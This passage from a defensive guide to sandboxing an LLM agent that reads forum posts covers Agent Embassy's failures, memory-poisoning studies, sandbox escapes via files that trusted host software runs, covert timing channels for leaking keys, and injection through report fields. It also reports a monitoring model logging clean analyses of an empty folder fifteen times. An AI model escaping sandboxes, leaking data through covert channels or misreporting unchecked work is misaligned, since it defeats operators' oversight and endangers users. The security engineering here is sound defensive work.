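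Agent Embassy puts the agent, a web proxy and a validator in separate containers. The arrows here show how data flows:

```
operator ---> inbox ---> agent ---> outbox ---> validator ---> operator
                           |
                           +------> web proxy ---> listed sites
```

The agent's container has much the same restrictions as the forum observer's, but with higher limits of 2 GB of memory and 100 processes. The agent reads its tasks from the inbox, which it can't change, and saves its results in the outbox. It can reach the internet only through the proxy.

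The proxy passes requests only to listed sites. The published example lists OpenAI's API and everything under `github.com`. Both accept data from anyone with an account, so an attacker could use the method from the Claude Cowork attack to bypass the outbox.

The validator is a Python script that watches the outbox. It rejects files that contain private keys or recognizable API keys, files that are too large, and symbolic links, which could point to files outside the outbox. It moves each rejected file to a subfolder of the outbox and adds a report of which rule the file broke. The developer also wanted a quarantine for files that the validator can't classify, but the published version only accepts or rejects files.

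The agent can influence the validator's decisions through the folder they share, although Ashita Orbis argues that it can't because the folder is their only connection. The agent chooses every byte that the validator reads, so it could exploit a flaw in the validator's code. An agent that can read the rejection reports in the outbox can find out which rule caught a file and try a different wording. It may also be able to replace a file after the validator has approved it.

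### What went wrong in use

The agent, a Kimi K2.5 model running in OpenClaw, first ran on Moltbook on January 31, 2026. The proxy's configuration was broken, so the developer bypassed it and gave the container direct network access. A malicious skill could then have sent data anywhere. Ashita Orbis calls the bypass "the wrong call", and the published version has a working proxy.

The validator looks for text shaped like a key, so an ordinary sentence that gives away a password will still pass. The developer had two other AI models review the agent's findings, one for format and signs of prompt injection, the other for usefulness. According to Ashita Orbis' *OpenClaw on Moltbook*, the reviewing models could judge whether a finding was well formed but not whether it was true.

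The worst failures were more mundane. A program called the gatekeeper was supposed to copy files from the outbox to a folder on the host, where a Claude Opus model analyzed them every three hours. Ashita Orbis' *The Observation System* explains that two scheduled jobs conflicted and the gatekeeper stopped running almost immediately. Claude then analyzed an empty folder 15 times in a row and produced a correctly formatted log entry each time, while the agent kept adding files to the outbox.

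On February 11, Moltbook suspended the agent for posting 21 comments in 22 minutes. The agent continued on another forum, 4claw, where it had been active for a week. Ashita Orbis' *The Agent's Side* reports that the monitoring system never detected the suspension or the agent's use of 4claw.

The developer gave up on structured monitoring but left the agent running for another 23 days, only glancing at the summaries it sent through Discord, a chat service. Ashita Orbis' *The Container That Forgot to Stop* (2026) reports that the subscription to the model lapsed around March 5. The container kept calling the model every ten minutes, and the provider refused every request, until the developer checked two days later. The agent's last status file still read "PROGRESS CONTINUOUS". The developer has since archived the project, concluding that the containment worked but the monitoring built on it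 failed.

The Discord summaries and the agent's public posts were additional output channels that bypassed the validator. Narrowing the outbox achieves little if the agent can publish free text elsewhere.

The dead gatekeeper also shows that an empty folder is ambiguous. It may mean that nothing happened, that the agent stopped or that the collection broke. The forum observer's launcher can avoid this ambiguity by storing exactly one record for every post, even if the record only marks a failed run. A missing record then always means a fault. An outside timer should alert the operator if no records arrive for several minutes, in case the launcher has stopped.

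### Why the outbox is not write-only

Podman and Docker both mount a shared folder either read-only or read-write, with read-write as the default. Neither engine has a write-only setting.

Agent Embassy's agent runs as user 1000 and owns the files it creates, so it can reread, overwrite and delete them. A hijacked agent could erase reports from runs before the hijacking. It could also find secrets in its files. According to Ashita Orbis, by March this agent had written its own Moltbook API key into at least ten files in its workspace, including an operating manual.

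The more serious danger is that the agent may follow what it rereads. *MemHarmBench* (Wang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) tested this with OpenClaw and Claude Code. In one example, an agent reads a note with an instruction to name a different company as the recipient of future expense payments. The researchers check whether the agent has saved the instruction to its memory, remove the note and start a new session with an ordinary request for an expense summary.

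Once an instruction from outside material had entered memory, agents followed it in 59% to 76% of later sessions, depending on the agent and the model. In 56% of sessions, on average, the agent followed the instruction, completed its task and showed no odd behavior, so a person who checked only whether the work looked finished would have missed the problem. In a separate test with Claude Code running GPT-5, four unrelated sessions in between reduced the rate only from 70% to 60%.

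These rates exclude cases where the agent never saved the instruction, and the main tasks included a request to adopt a working convention, which made the agent more likely to save one. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, the models in the main study, are well behind today's models. But a smaller test used the newer Claude Haiku 5.5, with the instruction hidden in a seller's image on a web page. In later sessions, the model favored the attacker's choice 40% of the time, compared with 2.5% after a clean image.

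*Bad Memory* (Gadgil, Alexander and colleagues, 2026) found it harder to get instructions into memory. The researchers' early attempts to use outside text to make Claude Code and Codex overwrite their own memory files mostly failed, so they planted the instructions by hand and measured the effects. Claude Opus 4.7 never obeyed an instruction to add code that would reveal the user's private key, but in nine of ten trials it installed a software library with known flaws.

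Claude Haiku 4.5 added the key-revealing code in six of ten trials, and in all ten when the researchers later ran a similar task. Gadgil and colleagues attribute the increase to the file from the first task, which already contained the code and made it look normal. Ten trials is a small sample, but the mechanism is plausible and requires only that the agent can read its own earlier work.

A model's reluctance to save a stranger's instructions doesn't stop an attacker's own code, which can write to the outbox directly.

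### Four ways to get closer

Linux and cloud storage services offer several ways to separate writing from reading. This table shows what an attacker who controls the observer could still do to output from earlier in the same run or from a previous run.

| Method | Reread it | Overwrite it | Delete it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary shared outbox | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Directory that the observer can't list | Yes, by name | Yes, by name | Yes, by name |
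| Pipe to a collector | Only bytes still in the pipe | No | Only bytes still in the pipe |
| Create-only storage credential | No | On some services | No |
| Landlock rules | No | Yes, by name | No, but it can overwrite the contents |

**An unlistable directory.** On a Linux directory, read permission allows a user to list the files, write permission to add and remove them, and execute permission to open them by name. An operator can grant the last two without the first:

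```bash
install -d -o collector -m 1733 /srv/outbox
```

The leading 1 stops users from deleting each other's files. But the observer owns the files it creates and knows their names, so it can open them again. A later observer can open them too, because every observer runs as user 20001. An attacker only has to get each observer to use the same file name. The collector, a trusted program on the host, should therefore copy each file to a private directory and delete the original. Moving the file is not enough, because a process that already has it open can keep changing it.

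**A pipe** is a small kernel buffer, normally 64 KiB, that carries bytes from one process to another. The forum observer already uses one, since its standard output leads to the launcher. The collector at the far end owns the store, and the container has no path to the store. An observer that owns its pipe may be able to reopen it for reading through `/proc` and take back bytes that the collector has not yet read. This does little harm, because those bytes never reached the store.

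Cloud storage services can issue a key that permits uploads but not reading, listing or deleting. Such a key may still allow overwriting, depending on the service. On Amazon S3, uploading a file under an existing name replaces the current version unless the operator configures such uploads to fail. If versioning is turned on, S3 keeps the old file, and an upload-only key can't remove it. Google Cloud's role for creating objects doesn't permit overwriting.

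The observer should not hold this key, for the same reason that it doesn't hold the model provider's key. The collector can use it to copy records to the cloud. An attacker who took over the collector could then add false records but not erase the true ones.

**Landlock.** Sandlock relies on this kernel feature. Salaün (2026), in *Landlock*, lists separate rights for reading, writing, listing, creating, deleting and truncating (shortening) files. A small program in the image could apply these rules and then start the observer:

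```
grant on /outbox:   MAKE_REG, WRITE_FILE
withhold:           READ_FILE, READ_DIR, REMOVE_FILE, TRUNCATE, REFER
```

`MAKE_REG` covers creating ordinary files and `REFER` covers moving them between directories. The observer can't remove the rules afterwards.

Landlock has no right that allows adding to a file without changing what is already there, so an observer that knows a file's name can overwrite it. Salaün also notes that Landlock can't yet stop a process from reading a file's size, dates and permissions, or from changing its dates and permissions. One run could therefore leave a short message for the next in a file's date. The rules don't cover files that a process opened before applying them, so the program has to apply them before it opens anything in the outbox.

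The pipe suits the forum observer best. It needs no shared directory, and the observer never has a file path for its stored report. If the collector keeps its records in one file, root can mark that file append-only with `chattr +a`, so the kernel blocks attempts to overwrite, shorten or delete it.

### Signals that come back

Even a pipe passes some information back to the writer. When the buffer is full, the kernel makes the writer wait until the reader takes some bytes, so the writer can measure the reader's speed.

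The military researchers Kang and Moskowitz worked on this problem in *A Pump for Rapid, Reliable, Secure Communication* (1993). In their setup, a computer with low-security data sends messages to one that holds secrets. If the receiver sends nothing back, the sender can't tell whether a message arrived or whether the receiver has crashed. If the receiver acknowledges each message, hostile software on both machines can use the timing of the acknowledgements to leak the secrets.

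The attack begins when the receiver stops taking messages, which fills the buffer between the two machines. From then on, the sender gets an acknowledgement only when the receiver makes room for another message, so the receiver controls the delay. A delay of *t* can stand for 0, and a delay of 2*t* for 1. Every sequence of signals that fills a time *k* ends in one of those two delays, so the number of possible sequences, N(*k*), follows the same rule as the Fibonacci numbers:

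```
N(k) = N(k - t) + N(k - 2t)

capacity = log2((1 + √5) / 2) / t  =  about 0.694 / t
```

If *t* is 10 milliseconds, the channel carries about 69 bits a second, enough to leak a 256-bit key in under four seconds. Using more than two delays raises the rate, but never above 1/*t*, which is 100 bits a second here.

Kang and Moskowitz proposed a trusted device, the Pump, that sits between the two machines and sends its own acknowledgements. It delays them by random amounts whose average follows the receiver's recent speed. This keeps legitimate traffic moving and makes the timing carry much less information, though it still carries some.

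The forum observer's situation is different because the receiving side is honest. However, an attacker who controls two observers could use the collector to pass messages between them. If all observers shared one queue, one could fill it, and another would notice that its own writes had slowed down. This would break Lampson's rule that a confined program must keep no memory between calls, even if each post got a fresh container. Detailed rejection notices would be worse, since the attacker could learn from them what the checks let through.

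The launcher prevents this by giving each observer its own pipe and sending no acknowledgement. The observer doesn't need one, because the launcher keeps track of which post it passed in and can retry that post once in a new container if no valid report arrives.

Agent Embassy's script for submitting tasks to the agent resent them without checking whether the previous attempt had worked, in one case producing 47 copies. Copies of the tasks also came back through the outbox as if they were findings. Ashita Orbis counted 84 files in one folder, but only seven were unique. The Pump numbers its messages so that it can recognize a repeat after a crash. The launcher can do the same by storing each report under its run and post numbers and accepting only one report per post.

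### How much a narrow channel carries

Suppose an observer watches a company's private logs and sends one record a minute, with four possible values: normal, unusual, attack and failed. Each record can carry at most log₂ 4 = 2 bits. Another observer can write up to 100 kilobytes of free text an hour.

| | Four values, once a minute | Free text |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Bits an hour | 120 | 800,000 |
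| Data a day | 360 bytes | 2.4 MB |
| Time to leak a 256-bit key | 128 minutes | 1.2 seconds |
| Time to leak 10 GB of logs | About 76,000 years | About 11 years |

The four-value channel is far too slow for stealing data in bulk, but an attacker could still leak a key through it in just two hours, which is another reason to keep keys out of the container.

The 2-bit limit also assumes that the attacker controls only the value. If the observer can also choose the second at which each record goes out, there are 4 × 60 = 240 possibilities a minute, or 7.9 bits, and the key leaks in 33 minutes. The collector should hold each record and release it exactly on the minute. If no record has arrived, it should release "failed", which is already one of the four values. Leaving a gap would add a fifth possibility and raise the limit to 2.3 bits.

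These limits hold however clever the attacker is, so they are more dependable than a validator that searches free text for secrets. They matter only if the attacker can see the records or something that depends on them, such as a public status page.

The forum observer's form can carry more information, at 6.6 bits a report. At 33,500 posts a day, all the observers together could send about 28 kilobytes a day. But each container handles one post, so a hostile post gets only one report, and the container holds no key to leak.

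An observer limited to a narrow form can't describe anything the operator didn't anticipate. The most valuable thing Agent Embassy's agent reported was a Moltbook skill stealing credentials, and no list of 96 reports would have included it. In such a case, the forum observer can only set the flag for operator review, and a person then has to read the original post.

### What the collector should check

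A pipe carries only bytes, whereas a shared folder can contain anything a filesystem supports. A collector that reads a shared folder therefore needs a defense against each kind of trick.

| Hostile output | What it could do | The collector's defense |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Huge files, or very many small ones | Fill the disk, or use up its supply of file entries | Put the outbox on its own small filesystem, with limits on both size and number of files |
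| Symbolic link | Make the collector read or overwrite a file on the host | Refuse to follow links anywhere in the path (`openat2` with `RESOLVE_NO_SYMLINKS`) |
| Hard link, a second name for the same file | Keep a way to change the file after the check | Reject files with more than one name, and store only a copy |
| Named pipe with a file's name | Make the collector wait forever | Open without waiting (`O_NONBLOCK`), then accept only regular files |
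| Name with a line break, a leading dash or terminal codes | Confuse a script, or alter what the operator sees on the screen | Ignore the name and assign a number |
| Oversized record | Exhaust the collector's memory | Read one byte more than the limit, and reject the record if that byte exists |
| File that changes during the check | Pass the check with one text and deliver another | Read the file once, then check and store that copy |

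Agent Embassy's validator rejects symbolic links and oversized files, but it checks files only after the agent has written them, so its size check can't prevent the disk from filling. Only a limit that the kernel enforces during the write can do that. For an outbox in memory, the mount options `size=10m,nr_inodes=1000` limit the total size to 10 MiB and the number of inodes to 1,000.

The operator also has to decide what happens when the store is full. If the collector makes observers wait, it sends them a signal. If it deletes the oldest records, an attacker can erase evidence by sending a flood of new ones. Rejecting new records and alerting the operator is better.

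The forum observer's launcher avoids most of these problems by reading at most 100 bytes and accepting only an exact match. It can then store a number instead of the text. One byte is enough to number the 96 possible reports and a failed run, and eight more can identify the post. At nine bytes each, a year of records would take up about 110 MB. These records would contain no text from the observer, but a false report could still mislead any software that acts on it.

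### Data diodes

A data diode makes a connection one-way in hardware. A typical one is an optical fiber with only a light source at one end and only a light sensor at the other. An attacker who controls the computers at both ends still can't send anything back through it. A pipe is one-way only because the kernel enforces it, and a kernel flaw such as Copy Fail could give an attacker a way around the pipe.

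*Experimental Results of Covert Channel Limitation in One Way Communication Systems* points out that a one-way channel is less reliable because the sender can't find out that a message was lost. Letting only acknowledgements back through would fix this, but it would also restore the covert channel. Even with a buffer between the two sides, that covert channel would still be large.

Diode operators can send each message several times instead. If the link loses 1% of messages at random, the forum observer would lose about 335 of its 33,500 daily reports by sending each once. Sending each three times would reduce the loss to one in a million, or about one report a month. Numbering the reports lets the collector detect when one is missing. Repetition doesn't help if the receiver is switched off, so the receiving side needs its own alarm.

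A data diode controls the direction of data but not its amount or meaning. If the diode leads from the observer to the store, a hijacked observer can still send stolen data at the link's full speed, and the collector still has to check every record. The diode keeps instructions in the store and signals from the collector from reaching the observer through that link, but this observer also receives posts and the model's replies by other routes.

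A diode is more useful for private logs when it points the other way, carrying them into a separate machine that runs both the observer and a local model and has no other connection. The observer can then read everything and send nothing out over a network. Somebody has to go to the machine and read the results on a screen, which may be acceptable for a power station's logs. For a public forum, a pipe and a list of 96 reports cost nothing and protect about everything that needs protecting.

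## When trusted software acts on the output: seven coding-agent findings

The forum observer's reports are useful only if something reads them, and everything that reads them runs outside the container. The Docker socket finding was one of seven about AI coding agents that Pillar Security published in July 2026. In most of the seven, the agent stayed inside its sandbox and wrote a file it had permission to write, and a program outside the sandbox later ran the file or followed its settings.

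### Seven findings in four groups

The findings concern Cursor, Codex, Gemini CLI and Antigravity, Google's code editor for working with AI agents. Cohen and colleagues sort the findings by the mistake behind each.

| Mistake | Product | What the agent could do | What acted outside the sandbox | Response |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A sandbox that allows whatever it does not forbid | Antigravity | Use a macOS feature missing from the list of prohibitions | The macOS app launcher | Google lowered the severity |
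| Project settings that work as code | Cursor | Write a settings file containing a command | Cursor's hook engine | Fixed in 3.0.0 |
| The same | Cursor | Replace the project's Python interpreter | The Python extension | Fixed in 3.1.2 |
| The same | Cursor | Create Git settings under an unprotected name | The Git extension | Fixed in 3.0.0 |
| The same | Antigravity | Write a task file | The editor's task runner | Google lowered the severity |
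| Approving commands by name | Codex | Change a Git setting with a command that looked read-only | Git, during a later command | Fixed in 0.95.0 |
| A privileged service within reach | Codex, Cursor, Gemini CLI | Contact Docker's engine | Docker's engine | Cursor fixed it; OpenAI called it informational; Google pointed to its documentation |

These sandboxes let the agent change the project folder while protecting the rest of the computer. That protection can fail if something outside the sandbox runs files from the folder. A code editor constantly reads the folder to find the right version of Python, show which files have changed or offer to build the program, and some of these features run whatever the folder specifies. People used to write and review the files in the folder, but now an agent may write them just after reading a stranger's instructions.

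Five of the seven findings fit this pattern closely. In the other two, the Docker and Antigravity sandbox cases, the agent reached an outside program directly, without having to leave a file for it.

### The Python environment and the workspace hook

A Python project often has a virtual environment, a folder that holds the project's libraries and the program that runs its code, called the interpreter. Cursor comes with an extension that runs outside the sandbox, searches each project for these environments, and starts every interpreter it finds to check its version. *The Week of Sandbox Escapes Day 3* (Lisichkin, 2026) showed that the agent could replace an interpreter with another program, which the extension would then run with the user's privileges.

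The extension recognizes an environment by its contents, so protecting folders with the usual environment names would not have helped. Lisichkin got the same result with unrelated folder names. The article recommends turning off the automatic search, or preventing the agent from creating or changing the files that make up an environment.

The second finding involved a hook, a command that a tool runs automatically at a certain moment, such as the end of the agent's turn. Claude Code can read hooks from a settings file in the project, and Cursor accepted the same file for compatibility. The agent could write a hook into that file, and Cursor would run it on the user's machine when the turn ended, without the approval it required for commands the agent ran itself. NVD's *CVE-2026-48124 Detail* (2026) rates the flaw's severity at 8.5 out of 10.

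Cohen and colleagues suggest asking the user to approve each hook, showing the command and the file it came from. They consider it a stronger defense to run hooks under the same restrictions as the agent's own commands, which also works when nobody reads the prompt. Miner (2026), in *The Agent Stayed in the Sandbox. The Command Still Ran*, adds that as tools adopt each other's formats, more files can trigger a command and nobody keeps a complete list of them.

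That is a problem for any defense that lists dangerous files. Antigravity already had such a list when its agent wrote the task file. Pillar Security argues that adding another entry would work only until somebody found the next omission, and recommends refusing all writes except a permitted few. NVIDIA advises blocking writes outside the project folder because some files outside it, such as a shell's startup script, run automatically. The Cursor findings show that the project folder contains such files too.

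### The vendors' responses

Cursor fixed all the flaws reported to it. NVD's *CVE-2026-73217 Detail* (2026), the entry for the Python finding, appeared three weeks after Pillar's series and gives a severity of 7.7. OpenAI fixed the Git finding in Codex and paid a bounty for a high-severity bug.

Google accepted both Antigravity reports as valid but lowered their severity. It judged the attacks difficult because they depend on social engineering or on a developer trusting a repository that contains hidden instructions. According to The Next Web's *Researchers escaped four top AI coding agents’ sandboxes without ever breaking them*, Google patched neither, though that may be too strong a claim about the task-file attack. According to a reply to Erick_Joseph's *Ah, did you change how the AI responds to security verifications?* on Google's developer forum, Antigravity 2.1.1 changed strict mode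 so that the agent must ask the user before opening the folder that holds task files. That version was released a month before Pillar's series.

The attacker does need a developer to open the wrong project, as Google says. The Cursor flaws similarly needed the agent to take in hostile material, and they still received high severity scores. Developers open strangers' projects all the time, and a trust prompt may not make them stop. Help Net Security's *Researchers broke the browsers built into VS Code, Cursor, Copilot, Codex* (2026) quotes Gal Weizman of Forever Security, who said that distrusting a project makes an AI coding tool unusable, "so everyone just hits 'Trust'". Google's argument doesn't apply to the forum observer, because its job is to read strangers' text.

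### How far an agent's reach extends

Cohen and colleagues conclude that the damage an agent can do includes "everything the agent can write that the host later trusts". Pillar has a commercial interest in this conclusion because it sells software that records what an agent wrote, which program outside the sandbox read it, and whether that program then ran something.

But other evidence supports Pillar's findings. Cursor and OpenAI issued fixes, which they had no reason to do unless the flaws were real. Kalendarov, Zamir and Beber, in *The Race to Ship AI Tools Left Security Behind. Part 1*, had already found the same pattern in April 2026 in tools from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. In one case, Claude Code's Linux sandbox protected a settings file from changes only if the file existed when the sandbox started, and by default it didn't. Anthropic fixed this in 16 days. The three researchers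 work for Cymulate, which, like Pillar, sells security products. Both firms demonstrated the attacks in tests, which don't show how often criminals use them.

The claim seems right, and it extends the reachability rule from services to files. A service has to be running when the agent contacts it, but trusted software can act on a file days after the container is gone.

Cohen and colleagues go too far when they add that an agent that writes other systems' future inputs "was never sandboxed in the first place". By that standard no useful agent has ever been sandboxed, because a person or another program always uses its output. Programs differ greatly in what a hostile file can make them do. Cursor's Python extension would run any program the agent left for it, while the forum observer's launcher accepts only an exact match with one of 96 reports.

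### One report and six readers

None of those 96 reports contains anything that a later program could run. But suppose the operator adds a note of up to 200 characters to the report so that the observer can describe something new, such as a malicious skill. An attacker takes over the observer while it is reading one post, and the attacker then writes the note. The report goes to six readers.

The operator first prints the note in a terminal. Terminals treat certain invisible characters as commands to move the cursor or erase a line, so the note could erase the label "attack" and print "ordinary" in its place. On some terminals, it could also put a command on the clipboard, which the operator might then paste by mistake. The program that prints reports should show control characters as visible symbols, as `cat -v` does.

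A web dashboard is riskier if it inserts the note into the page as HTML. The operator's browser could then run a script from the note, using the operator's login. The browser could also load an image from the attacker's server and send data out in the image's address, even though the observer's container has no network access. The dashboard should insert the note as plain text and use a Content Security Policy that makes the browser block inline scripts and outside content. It also shouldn't turn web addresses in the note into links.

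Saving the report as a web page and opening it in a coding assistant would be worse. According to Help Net Security, Forever Security found that a local page opened in Codex, VS Code or Claude Desktop could read files across the whole disk. Codex and VS Code had no fix as of October 29.

Next, somebody exports the reports to a spreadsheet. Spreadsheet programs treat a cell that starts with an equals sign as a formula, and some formulas can send the contents of other cells to a web address. The operator should import the note as text or leave it out of the export. Even without an attacker, importing into Excel can change a long post number, because Excel keeps only 15 digits. Anyone who looks up the changed number may find the wrong post.

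A log indexer collects records from many programs and makes them searchable. If it treats each line as a record, a line break in the note can create a second record that the observer had no permission to write, such as one marking the post as reviewed by a person. Logged text can also trigger actions. In 2021, a flaw in the Java logging library Log4j let text in a log message make the library fetch and run an attacker's code. The program that writes the records should encode line breaks, use fixed field names and tell the indexer not to interpret the note.

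The fifth reader is a language model that summarizes the day's reports. A report's note can contain a prompt injection, and the model may give the note more weight than a forum post because it comes from the operator's own system. Help Net Security's *An AI agent can pass every safety check and still leak secrets* (2026) describes a similar weakness in Codex, where a later stage of work can treat what an earlier stage wrote to a shared folder as trusted context. The summarizing model should receive only the fixed fields. If it has to read notes, it is an observer too and needs the same container.

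Finally, a person reads the report. The note might contain a claim that a moderator has already checked the post, or a request to log in somewhere to dismiss the alert. The review screen should label the note as unverified text based on a stranger's post. The operator should never run a command or visit an address that appears only in a note.

### A safe hand-over

The simplest defense is to leave out the note, and most observers can do without it. Two hundred plain characters can carry about 1,300 bits, roughly 200 times as much as the rest of the form. An operator who does want it could use this format:

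```
set by the launcher:   run number, post number, time
set by the observer:   topic    one of 16
                       label    ordinary, spam or attack
                       review   yes or no
                       note     up to 200 plain characters
```

The launcher sets the post number, so a hijacked observer can't attach its report to somebody else's post. "Plain characters" means unaccented letters, digits, spaces and ordinary punctuation, which excludes control codes and line breaks but still allows formulas and HTML.

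Comparing the report with a list is no longer enough, so the report has to be parsed. A small separate program can do this under its own account, with no access to the network or the container engine. The launcher shouldn't do it, because its access to the engine is effectively root access. The parser should reject unknown fields, values outside the permitted lists and any data after the end of the report.

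The parser should also reject a report that gives the same field twice. Some parsers keep the first value and others the last, so a checker might read "attack" where the dashboard later shows "ordinary". The parser shouldn't repair a faulty report, because a repair is a guess about what an attacker meant.

The parser passes on three small numbers and the text of the note. The launcher checks that each number is in range, in case an attacker has taken over the parser. It copies the note without interpreting it and stores it separately, and only the review screen displays it. The other five readers get the fixed fields.

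No report should automatically trigger a serious action. If the label "attack" suspended an account, attackers could try to get other people suspended, for example by tricking them into quoting an injection. If the label "ordinary" caused the stored copy of a post to be deleted, an attacker who obtained that label would also erase the evidence. Moving a post up the review queue is acceptable, since a mistake there wastes a few seconds of somebody's time.

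Trusted software can also act on output by publishing it. Elad Meged of Novee Security extracted secrets from an AI pipeline at Anthropic that read bug reports from strangers. According to Help Net Security, one stage approved a command because it looked safe, and another published the output by default. Meged argued that neither decision was wrong on its own.

The operator also needs a record of which input produced which report. Cohen and colleagues recommend recording whether a user, a repository or an agent created each file. For the observer, the launcher can store a hash of each post, the digest of the container image, and the model and prompt versions. At about 100 bytes a post, this comes to 1.2 GB a year. If a report is false, the operator can find every other post with the same text and rerun everything the same version processed. The launcher should also keep the posts themselves,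 because their authors may edit or delete them.

### When a valid report is false

Stricter parsing can't catch a deceived observer, because the observer's false report on a scam is identical to a correct report on a harmless post. The operator needs a second opinion on the post itself.

One way to get it is to run two observers and have the launcher compare their labels. Suppose each misses 2% of attacks. If their mistakes were unrelated, 0.04% of attacks would get past both. But a post that deceives one model is more likely than most to deceive another. If the second observer misses 30% of the attacks that get past the first, 0.6% get past both, which is 15 times as many.

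The two observers should therefore use models from different companies and different parsing libraries, and neither should see the other's report. Even then, an attacker can test a post against the popular models before publishing it. In Zscaler's test, the imitation DeBank site fooled two of 26 models, so the chance of it fooling both models in a random pair was 1 in 325. An attacker who knew which two models the operator used could have revised the wording until it fooled both.

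A second observer doubles the cost of the models and adds another key and another allowed destination. Handling disagreements may be a bigger burden. If the labels differ on 2% of 33,500 daily posts, a person has 670 posts to read each day, which takes nearly four hours at 20 seconds each. Automatically taking the more suspicious label saves that time but produces more false alarms, and an attacker could flood the forum with borderline posts to hide a malicious one.

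The other option is for people to read a random sample of posts and check the reports. Reading 300 a day at 30 seconds each takes two and a half hours. If 0.1% of reports are false, a day's sample has a 26% chance of including at least one, and a week's samples have an 88% chance. Finding none in a day is weak reassurance, because the true rate could still be almost 1% (at 95% confidence), or about 335 false reports a day. A single false report has less than a 1% chance of being in that day's sample, so sampling is a poor defense against a targeted attack.

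Part of the sample can concentrate on riskier posts, such as long ones or those from new accounts, but part should stay random because attackers may work out how the riskier posts are chosen. Reviewers should see both the post as it appears on the forum and the text that the model received. Saxton's fake council page showed how much the two can differ.

The operator can also mix in test posts whose correct labels are known. These take little effort and quickly reveal an observer that has stopped working or a reviewer who has stopped paying attention. They only measure how well the observer and reviewer handle tricks the operator knows, so the operator should add each new trick that is discovered to the set.

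## Giving the observer its own kernel: gVisor and microVMs

A fixed list of reports protects the programs and people that read them, but the observer's container still shares the host's kernel. An attacker who takes over the parser can look for flaws in that kernel, such as Copy Fail. The operator can reduce this danger by putting a second kernel between the observer and the host. gVisor's kernel is an ordinary program that imitates Linux, while a microVM runs a real Linux kernel.

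### Opening one file in three sandboxes

Suppose the observer opens its prompt file. Its program makes a system call, `openat`, that gives the file's path.

When a program in an ordinary container opens a file, the call goes straight to the host's kernel. The seccomp filter checks the call's number. The kernel then follows the path through the container's mounts, checks permissions, finds the file in the image's layers and returns a file descriptor, a number that the program uses to read the file. All of this code has full power over the host, and gVisor's documentation describes a program in this position as "only one system call away from host compromise". An attacker needs only one usable flaw in the parts of the kernel that the container can reach.

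With gVisor, the program's call never reaches the host's kernel in its original form. gVisor intercepts it and hands it to the Sentry, a program written in Go that reimplements Linux's system calls, memory management and filesystems. The Sentry follows the path and checks permissions with its own code. To reach the real file, it depends on the Gofer, a separate process that manages the container's files. By default, the Gofer gives the Sentry descriptors for the container's directories at the start, and the Sentry uses them to open files on the host. gVisor's *Security Model* describes a stricter setting, in which the Gofer opens every file and the Sentry's seccomp filter blocks the Sentry from opening any.

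An attacker has to compromise the Sentry and then the host's kernel, which they can reach only through the few system calls the Sentry is allowed to make. The two share no code, so a flaw in one is unlikely to exist in the other. The Sentry is also written in Go, which prevents most of the memory errors behind attacks on Linux, a kernel written mainly in C.

In a microVM run by Amazon's Firecracker, the call goes to the guest kernel, which runs inside the virtual machine. This kernel checks permissions and looks for the file's contents in its own page cache. If they aren't there, the kernel's disk driver leaves a request in shared memory. KVM, the part of the host's kernel that runs virtual machines, alerts Firecracker, which reads the data from a disk image on the host.

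An attacker usually has to become root in the guest, then find a flaw in either KVM or Firecracker. A KVM flaw leads directly to the host's kernel, while a Firecracker flaw leaves the attacker inside an ordinary host process, which has a seccomp filter and normally runs under a companion program called the jailer. AWS's *CVE-2026-1386* (2026) calls the jailer a second line of defense.

| Sandbox | What handles the program's call | What the attacker must defeat |
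| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary container | The host's kernel | The host's kernel |
| gVisor | The Sentry, with help from the Gofer | The Sentry, then the host's kernel through a short list of calls |
| Firecracker microVM | The guest kernel, then Firecracker for the disk | Usually the guest kernel, then either KVM or Firecracker and its restrictions |

Each microVM has its own page cache, which would have kept Copy Fail from spreading between observers. gVisor sandboxes read files through the host's page cache, but the attacker's code inside one couldn't have reached the flawed encryption routines in the host's kernel.

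Dangerzone opens suspicious documents to make safe copies of them, so it has much the same problem as the observer's parser. gVisor's *Safe Ride into the Dangerzone* (2024) lists what Dangerzone's ordinary container had left exposed, including the kernel's network code and, because the container was writable, the kernel's filesystem code. The observer's command already restricts both.

### What a second kernel costs

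Anthropic estimates gVisor's overhead by type of work. Pure computation has almost no overhead, because it makes no system calls. Simple system calls take about twice as long. Programs that constantly open and close files may run 10 to 200 times slower.

Few programs spend all their time opening files. gVisor (2021) reports that at the Chinese payments company Ant, after much tuning, 70% of applications had less than 1% overhead and another 25% had less than 3%. The Sentry later gained direct access to files, which more than doubled the speed of a test that repeatedly looks up a file's details, according to gVisor (2023).

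For the forum observer, the slow part would be loading its libraries. If it opens 1,000 files and each takes 20 microseconds, an ordinary container needs 20 milliseconds. gVisor would be 10 to 200 times slower, taking 0.2 to 4 seconds. Four seconds would be annoying in a ten-second run, so the loading time is worth measuring. Packing the libraries into fewer files would reduce it.

The operator can also skip the loading by saving a sandbox after it has started and restoring a copy for each post. *Blink and it's back* (Chen, Ranjan and colleagues, 2026) reports restoring a 2 GiB gVisor sandbox in 939 milliseconds from disk and 71 from the page cache. If restore time grows in proportion to size, a sandbox holding a 4 GB local model would take about two seconds from disk. That would make it practical to give each post a fresh copy of the model too, at least if the model runs on the CPU.

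Firecracker can start a virtual machine in under 125 milliseconds with less than 5 MiB of memory overhead, according to Anthropic. Starting one for each of 33,500 posts a day would take about 70 minutes in total, and each start would take a little over 1% of the time of a ten-second run. The 5 MiB doesn't include the memory that the guest kernel and the observer use.

gVisor is the easier change. After installing it, the operator adds `--runtime=runsc` to the observer's command. gVisor's own settings also need `--host-uds=open`, because by default a sandbox can't connect to a Unix socket on the host, and the observer needs one to contact its model proxy.

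The launcher should test for gVisor too, since a command without the runtime option starts an ordinary container without warning. A test program can read the kernel log, which in gVisor begins "Starting gVisor...". Some of the earlier tests will need new expected results, because the Sentry now supplies the files in `/proc`. The limit of 32 tasks may also be too low, because the Sentry's own threads count toward it.

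### When the model needs a graphics card

A local model large enough to be useful probably needs a graphics card, and giving the sandbox access to one exposes part of the host kernel to it again. In *Multi-Agent gVisor Isolation (MAGI)*, Perot and Chen (2026) ran a model server inside gVisor with access to a graphics card. They installed NVIDIA's driver on the host and turned on nvproxy, the part of gVisor that passes requests from the sandbox to that driver.

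gVisor normally avoids passing on specialized device requests. Here it makes an exception, so an attacker in the sandbox can look for flaws in the host's driver. Perot and Chen allowed every driver function for their demonstration. A model server needs only the computing functions, so an operator can leave out those for graphics and video.

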